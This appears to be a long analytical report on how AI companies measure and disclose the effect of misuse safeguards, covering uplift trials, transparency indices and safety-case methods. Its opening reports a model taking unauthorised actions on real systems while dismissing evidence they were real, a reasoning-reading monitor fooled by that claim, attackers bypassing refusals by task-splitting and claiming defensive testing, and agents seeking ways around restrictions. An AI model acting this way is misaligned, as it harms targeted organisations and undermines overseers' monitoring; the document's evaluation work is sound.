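In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think they were in a simulation. It now also blames recklessness and biased reasoning. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the signs of a real system, but mostly explained them away or ignored them while pursuing the task.

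Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audits had never included a cyber exercise with no permitted solution, in which some signs pointed to a simulation and others to a real environment.

The audits also didn't settle the choice between two ways of training Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version on tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. It trained the other without those tasks and penalised it for asking the user unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable.

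Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a broader set of the same kind of task. Across 60 simulated runs, this copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a useful rate of misbehaviour, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. The count also excludes a separate case, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

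METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks. Its November 2026 report on Anthropic covers the company's use of AI in its own research, not the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Replaying the incidents with safeguards on

Anthropic had kept the transcripts of the three incidents it studied in depth, so it could test whether its other safeguards would have stopped them. It tried the cyber classifiers from its recent models, the auto-mode classifier that screens each action in Claude Code, and an offline monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness in records of a model's actions.

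| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode, share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions | Flagged the incident |

The cyber classifiers look best, but they would have stopped the authorised exercise too. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. When researchers gave them only the model's actions, they still flagged over 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. The replay is therefore good evidence that the classifiers detect hacking, but not that they can tell authorised hacking from unauthorised hacking.

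The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the model's actions, without its reasoning, the share of actions flagged rose to about 50%. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can evidently repeat the model's mistakes, which makes it a less independent check than it appears.

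Anthropic reports that its newest monitors, which can halt a run in progress, reliably catch these behaviours. But the company built them after the incidents, to catch attempts to escape a test environment. It is unknown how well they would catch a different kind of failure.

The company also turned the incidents into a simulated test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. The drop from 82% is encouraging, but the lower rates are not estimates of how often these models would attack a real system.

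### Why misuse records don't give a success rate

In one well-documented case of deliberate misuse, a model's trained refusals failed and monitoring caught the activity late. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers got past the refusals by splitting the work into small tasks that looked innocent and telling the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic's monitoring detected the activity in September, and over the next ten days the company banned the accounts as it identified them.

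The case proves that this way around the refusals can work, but not how often it does. Suppose a company catches 100 people misusing its model in a year. Its records would look the same whether another 10 people escaped notice, meaning it caught 91% of the misusers, or another 9,900 did, meaning it caught 1%.

A company can miss things when it searches its own records, as Anthropic did in its first search, and outsiders learn only what somebody publishes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* reports that a group called Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts that AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made on a German wiki. The agents were sharing answers and looking for ways around their restrictions. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI chose not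 to disclose the incident until Reuters made it public. OpenAI said AI developers have no clear standard yet for reporting such behaviour.

A mitigation's successes are even harder to count than its failures. Someone who decides not to misuse a model after hearing that it is well protected leaves no record, and someone who gives up after one refusal leaves only a blocked question that may look just like a curious student's.

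People blocked by one model can also switch to another. Suppose 100 people would succeed with an unprotected model, and a new filter stops 80 of them. If 60 of those 80 then succeed with a competitor's model, total successes fall only from 100 to 80. The filter has prevented 20 successes, although the company's records show 80 people stopped.

### Uplift trials

Randomised trials avoid these problems because researchers decide in advance who gets access to what, then record everyone's results. In AI safety, such trials usually measure *uplift*, which is how much a system raises a person's ability to do something harmful beyond what other tools already allow. Researchers use the word loosely, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the phrase doesn't specify the study's design, what is being estimated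 or the expected direction of the effect.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose making uplift trials a standard part of safety evaluation. They define uplift as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

They want at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-only condition helps show whether people contribute anything or just pass on the AI's answers.

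Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They therefore want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. If a trial finds no significant effect, they want researchers to run an equivalence test before claiming the model is safe. They also suggest that government AI safety institutes host confidential preregistration, so that researchers can commit to a plan without publishing dangerous details.

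The ratio is easy to read but doesn't show the size of the risk. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give $U = 5$, although the second adds a hundred times as many successes. If nobody succeeds without AI, $U$ is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system has created a new capability. In a small trial, though, zero successes may only mean that success is rare. Reporting both success rates alongside the ratio would avoid most of these problems.

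A single measure of success can also miss how AI helps or hinders people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points in a procedure and recording how people use the AI. In that study, volunteers became confused when the AI invented details about the laboratory equipment.

### A laboratory trial with the safety classifiers off

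*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions without a teacher or written protocols. The people assessing the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

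The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that together model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so chance could easily explain the difference.

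The AI group did better on some other measures. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, the team built a statistical model to pool the results. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with anything from a small handicap to a substantial benefit.

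So few people finished all three tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results still seem to rule out the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, at least for these novices and models. More capable models, or people more skilled at using them, might do better. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

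The models in the trial "did not have safety classifiers enabled", so classifiers can't explain the weak effect. The trial also had no third group using the same models with the classifiers on, so it can't show how much they would have reduced novices' success.

### A computer-based trial with safeguards on

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a trial of work on paper and on computers. Biology novices worked on difficult questions and coding problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 with technical backgrounds each worked either only with AI or only without it.

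Novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a large improvement of roughly three and a half times. The paper's summary describes people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, novices using AI beat experts who had only the internet. On many tasks, the best model working alone did better than novices using AI, so the novices weren't getting everything they could from it.

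Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and they conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no comparison group using the models with safeguards off. Participants who didn't mention a problem may still have received less help than an unguarded model would have given. They could also switch between several companies' models, so a refusal from one may not have hindered them much. And if the companies never meant to block these questions, the models' answers weren't safeguard failures.

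This trial found a large effect with safeguards on, while the laboratory trial found little effect with the classifiers off. The difference between answering questions about biology and keeping cells alive probably affected these results far more than the safeguards did, so the comparison doesn't show that safeguards increase uplift.

### The missing design

Measuring how much a safeguard reduces uplift requires three groups doing the same task: one without AI, one using a model with its safeguards off, and one using the same model with them on. If $P$ is the share of each group that succeeds, the share of the uplift that the safeguards remove is

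$$\frac{P_{\text{off}} - P_{\text{on}}}{P_{\text{off}} - P_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose 5% succeed without AI, 15% with an unguarded model and 7% with a guarded one. The safeguards remove 8 of the 10 percentage points that AI adds, or 80%. The guarded model still provides the other 2 points of uplift. If the unguarded model adds nothing, the formula is undefined, because there is no uplift to remove.

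Neither trial had all three groups, and the three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend don't include a comparison of safeguards on and off. A developer comparing RLHF with a runtime filter would need more groups, with each mitigation active separately. "Safeguards off" would also need a precise definition, because turning off a classifier, as in the laboratory trial, leaves any trained refusals in place.

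Cost is one obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.95)}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

people. That is more than five times as many as in either group of the laboratory trial. Measuring progress through each step, rather than only completion, could reduce the number needed.

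Choosing the task is harder. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use safer tasks that need similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that success on such a task predicts success on related ones. But a filter that works properly may allow the harmless task while blocking the dangerous one it replaces. The groups with and without the filter would then do equally well, and the filter would look useless. For a fair test, the developer would have to make the filter treat the substitute task as forbidden.

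Researchers would also need to record which layer blocked each request. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested six combinations of a biology assistant and an added filter, and two passed the main test of selective blocking. Both used Claude Opus, whose provider had already refused risky questions 55.3 percentage points more often than matched harmless ones. The added filter narrowed that gap by 4.3 points in one combination and left it unchanged in the other, so it would have been wrong to credit the filters with the good result. Mahato uses "uplift" to mean changes in benchmark results and did not measure what people could do.

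### What experts think works

Policymakers often turn to expert opinion where trials are missing. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 experts about 27 mitigations. Their fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The experts rated a broad range of the measures as effective and technically feasible, and stressed outside scrutiny, proactive evaluation and transparency.

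The survey measured what experts believed in 2024, before Anthropic published its tests of constitutional classifiers. Agreement among 76 people is also weaker evidence if most of them rely on the same few studies. Outside scrutiny can help block harmful answers only if someone acts on what it reveals.

In a companion study to the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no increase. Researchers can use expert judgement to help choose which mitigations to test first, but not to measure how much harm a mitigation prevents.

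## What companies disclose about their mitigations, and why no common measure exists

AI companies publish so little about how they test their mitigations that outsiders may conclude they have no rigorous way of doing it. That complaint could describe three different situations:

- *No measure*: the company has never measured how much harm a mitigation prevents.
- *Unpublished measure*: the company has measured this but kept the result private.
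- *Incomparable measure*: the company has published a result, but nobody can set it beside another company's.

When a company reports no measure of how well a mitigation works, outsiders can't tell whether it has none or hasn't published one. A company without one has to do research to develop it, not just release a document. The best evidence that some measures don't exist is that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, lists assessing safety training as an open problem. Other measures seem to exist but remain unpublished. Google wrote that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models, so it had presumably counted refusals, but it gave no rates.

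Many companies have a *safety framework*, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities would require which precautions. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the number of companies with one had more than doubled, but the overall effectiveness of their safeguards "remains uncertain". A framework can specify when a company needs a safeguard without measuring how much harm the safeguard prevents. Even with these frameworks, the leading companies publish little evidence about whether their mitigations work.

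### What the transparency index found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checked 13 companies against 100 indicators. Each indicator records whether a company has published a particular piece of information, and five of them concern mitigations in the model itself.

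| What the company has published | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A list of the mitigations it applied after pretraining | 8 |
| Which risks each mitigation addresses | 5 |
| An evaluation of the mitigations' impact | 3 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat that evaluation | 0 |
| How it protects the model's weights from theft | 8 |

Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published an evaluation. IBM met 95 of the 100 indicators, the highest score in the index's history, but even IBM didn't publish enough for outsiders to repeat its tests of mitigations.

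The question about impact covers only mitigations applied after pretraining, such as RLHF and constitutional AI. Wan and colleagues ask separately about protections around a model in use, and companies did much better there, averaging 75%. But companies score on those indicators by describing their protections, regardless of how well they work. The indicators on training data likewise cover how and why a company processes its data, but not how filtering changed the model.

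According to the results page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects a harder test, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Some companies also became more secretive. For example, in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

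The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into answering. Totals rose by almost 10 points on average after companies saw their draft scores and responded. Anthropic and xAI submitted no report, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. The assessed models, including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, are now old, and the companies may disclose more about their current ones.

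### What the safety grades measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than disclosure. In the latest edition, from July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These are the results from both indices for the four companies that FAR.AI tested:

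| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation indicators met, 2025 (out of 5) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Grade for safety framework, 2026 | B− | C+ | C | D |
| Grade for information sharing, 2026 | B+ | B− | B− | D |
| Overall grade, 2026 | C+ | C | C | F |

Google came third and xAI last in FAR.AI's attack test too, so companies that disclose more may have stronger safeguards. But a random ordering of four companies would put those two in the same places one time in 12. Companies with more money and staff may also do better at both disclosure and safeguards, without either causing the other.

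eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades don't certify how safely any model performs in production. They combine technical work with governance and transparency, and the reviewers also criticised Anthropic for its military work. A company could therefore improve its grade without making its model harder to misuse.

The index and the controlled experiments assess different things, so their results can seem to contradict each other. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have some of the best published evidence of any mitigation, yet the index's reviewers named them among several attempts at "existential safety" that they judged "entirely inadequate". The experiments tested whether classifiers stop people from extracting dangerous information. The reviewers asked whether companies are ready for AI systems that people might lose control of,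 and even a classifier that reliably blocks dangerous information can contribute little to that.

Reviewers for the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) welcomed new safety frameworks from Meta and xAI but found them limited in scope, measurability and independent oversight. Only Meta had defined its risk thresholds by outcomes, which is closer to what is needed to measure harm. But the reviewers thought Meta had set the trigger for mitigation too high and that it was unclear who would make the decision.

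Frameworks have also become less binding. The 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the voluntary system starting to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. Weaker pledges may also give companies less reason to measure mitigations well, because a company that has promised to stop unless its safeguards are good enough has to define "good enough" and test for it.

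### Results before and after mitigation

Neither index shows what a company's model would do without its mitigations. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues looked for this baseline in six companies' safety reports for their paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). They did the work at FAR.AI and summarised it in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025).

| Company and model | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
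|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | Nothing |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Nothing | More refusals than earlier models, without rates |
| Alibaba, Qwen | Nothing | A brief evaluation |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | Nothing | Nothing |

The sixth company, Meta, reported in one sentence that it had found Llama 3.1 gave malicious users no meaningful uplift. It didn't say whether it had tested the model before or after mitigation. In separate cybersecurity tests, Meta described some models as running "without guardrails", but they still refused requests, so some safety training evidently remained. Anthropic's term "low-refusal" was also unclear, because the company didn't report how often those versions of its models refused.

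Google's results had another gap, because a refusal rate for the standard Gemini 1.5 doesn't apply to versions that customers have fine-tuned. Bowen and colleagues note that Google's cloud service let customers fine-tune the model on any data they chose, which made the safeguards easy to remove.

Bowen and colleagues then tested four models to show how the two kinds of result can complement each other. They had no access to versions without mitigations, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe.

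| Model | Chemistry accuracy | Unsafe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge, but GPT-4o shared it far more often. With only 39 requests, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's rate runs from about 34% to 66%, which is still well above the other models' rates. The test can't distinguish the other three models from one another, since 10% and 15% differ by only two requests.

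Bowen and colleagues use such pairs of results to decide what a company should do next. If a model has dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses to share it, the company should concentrate on protecting the weights from theft and preventing harmful fine-tuning. If the model shares the knowledge, the company needs stronger mitigations before release. They chose the limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance only as examples. If the accuracy limit were 80%, all four models would count as having acceptably little dangerous knowledge.

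However, the table doesn't show how much any mitigation achieved. Accuracy on chemistry questions measures a model's ability, and the share of unsafe requests answered measures how often it complies, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. To find the effect of o1's mitigations, someone would have to send the same 39 requests to a version of o1 without them. Bowen and colleagues came closer to this by fine-tuning open Llama 3 models to be helpful only. Refusals fell sharply while chemistry accuracy held up, so the original safety training had mainly changed how often the models refused.

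### The best disclosures still don't match

The strongest published evidence goes further than either index requires. Anthropic measured the effect of each layer of defence by replaying its bounty hunters' prompts. It also reported tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share weights but not safeguards, and checked whether its classifiers would have stopped the 2026 hacking incidents. OpenAI published results for o1 from before and after mitigation, and later admitted that its newer models had become less resistant to jailbreaks.

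These disclosures show that both companies measure their mitigations, but not whether Anthropic's prevent more harm than OpenAI's. Anthropic's replay used prompts that people had written to jailbreak a Claude model, while OpenAI's o1 results come from its own tasks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The companies also used different graders and baselines.

Google and xAI disclosed less that can be compared. In the 2025 transparency index, Google received credit for listing Gemini 2.5's mitigations and describing how it protects the model's weights, but not for evaluating the mitigations' impact. xAI received no credit on any of the five mitigation indicators for Grok 3. These scores don't show that either company's mitigations were ineffective or that either company had no internal results.

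The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the largest review of the evidence, is also cautious. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. According to the report, developers have made safeguards harder to get past, but attackers "still succeed at a high rate". It also notes that some safeguards have much more real-world evidence behind them than others, and that there are fundamental limits to protecting models whose weights are public.

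Much of the available evidence comes from the AI industry. The report series puts an asterisk beside any source published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors at for-profit AI companies. All three sources that the 2026 report cites for the growing use of layered safeguards have an asterisk. iAfrica notes that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests. Developers have the best access to their systems, but they also choose which results to publish.

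### Why baselines are missing

There are several plausible reasons why no common measure exists. Most of the conditions behind them are well documented, but how much each reason explains is usually an inference, because companies seldom say why they left a figure out of a report.

Companies keep models without mitigations private because such a model could do serious damage if it leaked, so outside evaluators have mostly tested finished products. Sometimes no unmitigated version exists, because the developer trained the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. The developer then has to build a version trained only to be helpful, specially for testing, which creates another dangerous set of weights to protect.

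This explains why outsiders can't measure a baseline, but not why companies don't publish one. Anthropic already builds helpful-only versions, and could publish their failure rates beside the finished model's without sharing any weights. Companies can also give outsiders controlled access. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each relaxed some safeguards for the other's testers. OpenAI has since agreed to allow some form of embedded outside evaluators, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. Whether they can compare systems with and without particular mitigations will depend on the access they get.

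Companies also change several mitigations at once. A new model may have new training data, a revised constitution, different preference data and better classifiers, so a lower failure rate can't be credited to any one of them. Testing every combination of four mitigations would take $2^4 = 16$ versions, which is too many to train for a large model. A developer could instead test five versions: the full system and four others that each lack one mitigation.

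Testing mitigations by removing one at a time can mislead when they overlap. Suppose two classifiers each catch the same 90 of 100 harmful requests. Turning off either one changes nothing, because the other still catches all 90. A developer who concluded that neither was needed and removed both would let all 100 through. At least one test therefore has to turn off both. This is easy for runtime filters but hard for training methods, so the difficulty of isolating mitigations justifies missing results on RLHF more than on classifiers.

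In place of a baseline, companies often compare a model with its predecessor, as Google did for Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 5. The comparison is easy to make, but it favors companies whose earlier models failed more often. Suppose that on the same test, company A cuts its failure rate from 10% to 5% and company B cuts its rate from 1% to 0.8%. A can report that it halved failures, while B can report only that it cut them by a fifth, although A's new model still fails more than six times as often as B's.

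### Secrecy, cost and commercial risk

Companies worry that details about mitigations will help attackers. This is a strong reason to withhold successful jailbreaks or the exact rules of a classifier, but a weaker reason to withhold an overall failure rate, from which an attacker learns little about how to cause a failure. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google give security as a reason for withholding some information, yet both disclose enough about how they protect their weights to receive credit for the indicator on that topic.

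The transparency index's reproducibility indicator requires developers to publish a test's code and prompts, but other developers can then train on the prompts and attackers can study which ones worked. That may be why none of the 13 companies met it. A shared obstacle explains this result as plausibly as a choice to be secretive does. The index argues for more openness because companies in the same market score anywhere from 14 to 95, so secrecy must be largely a choice, but the companies didn't differ on this indicator.

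IBM's high score is also an imperfect example for the leading AI companies to follow. IBM disclosed total costs of about $10 million for its Granite model, which has 8 billion parameters. Publishing how to get past the mitigations of a model this small would probably do less damage than doing the same for Mythos 5.

Competition is a less certain explanation. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies keep quiet about their computing power to protect a commercial advantage. Companies might also hide good safety training methods from rivals, but that is an inference, and a company can publish a method's effect without revealing the method.

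Cost explains some gaps better than others. Pretraining a second model or running an uplift trial is expensive, but replaying saved prompts with a classifier switched off costs little. Staff time is also limited, and one company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a transparency report. The share of companies that agreed to submit one fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, which suggests that voluntary reporting has become a lower priority. But participation has grown elsewhere. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in 2025.

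Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies published evaluations of their models' abilities, but only 4 evaluated risks before release and published the results at launch. This pattern is the main evidence for the idea that companies hide weak results for commercial reasons, since good results on ability tests attract customers, while evidence of risk could be used in a lawsuit. But ability tests are also cheaper and more standardised, which would produce the same pattern even if companies had no wish to hide bad results.

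Publishing a baseline also creates a commercial problem, because the more harm a mitigation prevents, the more dangerous the model must have been without it. A company that reports a fall in harmful answers from 40% to 2% shows that its mitigation works, but also reveals how harmful the model could be if someone stole the weights and removed the mitigation. A competitor that reports only the 2% looks just as safe without revealing this. Even a company with excellent mitigations would therefore have a motive to leave out the baseline, though no published source shows that companies reason this way.

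However, Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results that make them look bad, including Anthropic's account of its models breaking into real organisations. But OpenAI kept quiet about its agents' posts on a German wiki until Reuters reported them. Commercial caution probably affects some disclosures, but it can't be the whole explanation.

### Different definitions of harm

Companies disagree about what their mitigations should prevent, so the same answer from a model can count as a failure at one company and a success at another. Wan and colleagues found that developers describe risks and mitigations in their own ways. The 2025 index therefore accepts each company's own list of risks, which nine companies published.

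Differing definitions are the explanation with the clearest evidence, but they matter much more for some subjects than others. Companies broadly agree that a model shouldn't help anyone make a chemical weapon, and FAR.AI was able to test four companies' products on the same requests about such weapons. Definitions are a much bigger obstacle for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask similar questions, and for political or sexual content. A common measure could therefore start with a few subjects on which companies agree and leave the rest to each company's policy.

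Even when companies agree on what is forbidden, one may count any useful detail as a failure while another counts only a complete set of instructions. A common measure would therefore also require their graders to apply the same threshold.

### What outside researchers can report

Outside researchers could fill some of the gaps, but they may fear that a company will close their accounts or sue them for trying to break its safeguards. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to take legal action against research done in good faith. The transparency index has separate indicators for safe harbour policies, bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws) and procedures for disclosing flaws responsibly. These are among its seven indicators on monitoring after release. Companies met 43% of the seven on average, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none.

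Those scores reflect a lack of published policies. They don't measure how many studies researchers abandoned as a result, and FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Tech Against Terrorism all published critical comparisons anyway. With better protection, researchers would probably report more flaws, especially researchers without an organisation behind them. But they still wouldn't have a baseline, because being able to report a jailbreak safely doesn't give them access to the model without its safeguards.

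### The case against setting a standard too early

Companies seldom set out a full argument against common standards, but their practices and the objections that Bowen and colleagues consider suggest one. Perhaps the best objection is that a safety case needs only one convincing argument that the system is safe enough. A company may see no need to measure how well a model refuses if the model lacks dangerous knowledge, or to measure what a reliably refusing model would do if it didn't refuse. On this view, requiring both results would waste effort that could go into making the system safer.

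Bowen and colleagues reply that test results should also help people plan ahead. If a model is harmless because it knows too little, its successor may know more, and the developer will then want to know whether the refusals work. The baseline also shows how bad the consequences could be if a new jailbreak defeats a model that now refuses reliably. Their reply is strongest for the most capable models. A full set of tests before and after mitigation may not be worth running on a small model with no dangerous knowledge.

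A premature standard could also focus attention on the wrong test. Most of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed use single exchanges, yet the most serious incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved models working through long tasks with tools. A standard built around chat refusals would have missed those incidents and encouraged developers to train for the test. One company that declined to take part in the transparency index argued that this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for firms that sell mainly to other businesses. A business customer may add its own safeguards, but it would need to know how well the developer's safeguards work to decide which to add.

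These objections are reasonable against making every company use one fixed benchmark, but much weaker against each company publishing its own results with and without a mitigation, on whatever test it already trusts. Such results wouldn't be comparable between companies, but they would let outsiders see whether each company's mitigations had any effect. Developers could also start publishing them before anyone agrees on a standard.

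## What a framework for measuring mitigations would need

A company that published its results with and without each mitigation would still have to decide which attackers to test against, how low the failure rate must be, and what to do when it rises. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* organises these decisions into five steps. The steps cover safeguards against misuse but not the protection of a model's weights from theft.

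### The Institute's five steps

1. *State the requirements.* The company turns its rules for users into requirements for its safeguards. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with it". The company should also name the attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. *List the safeguards.* System safeguards, such as classifiers, stop people who can use the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep some people out altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective as attacks change. The company can withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers.
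3. *Gather evidence.* The company attacks the safeguards with human testers, fixed sets of prompts or automated methods, together or one at a time. Outsiders should either collect some of the evidence or check what the company has collected.
4. *Plan reassessment.* The company commits to repeating its tests after release, because people keep inventing jailbreaks.
5. *Judge whether this is enough.* The company writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. The Institute sees value in showing it to outside critics and publishing a version with sensitive parts removed.

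The Institute also provides a template of questions, which would make companies' answers easier to compare. But each company sets its own requirements, and a weak requirement makes every later step easier. For example, a requirement to refuse only openly malicious requests would be weak, because Tech Against Terrorism found that models answer more readily when users say they are safety researchers.

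### From hours of attack to an estimate of harm

A developer that judges its own evidence sufficient needs some way to connect its test results to harm. One way is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help. In the second kind, used once a model can give such help, the developer has to argue that its mitigations stop people from getting it.

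In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the Institute, set out a mitigation-based case for an imaginary developer. The developer wants to show that releasing its model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The attacker they consider is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on inputs and outputs, checks identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reported jailbreaks and updates its defences every 24 hours.

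Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to a particular harm. A red team then tries to get the guarded model to answer them. A grader scores each answer against a baseline, the unguarded model's answer, from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the baseline). The result is a curve for each tester, showing the number of requests they got answered against the hours they spent.

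Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. The size of the penalty is based on how long a separate team takes to get past the identity checks.

The next step converts hours into a chance of success. Suppose an attacker with the unguarded model makes $Q$ requests a week, so that $r$ requests take $r/Q$ weeks. The safeguards add $E(r)$ weeks of evasion. If $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ is the chance of success after $t$ weeks with the unguarded model, the chance with the guarded one satisfies

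$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

The attacker eventually gets the same help but needs longer to get it. Safeguards therefore prevent harm in this model only because people run out of patience. If there are $a$ attempts a year, each success does damage $D$, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long attackers persist, the expected damage per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

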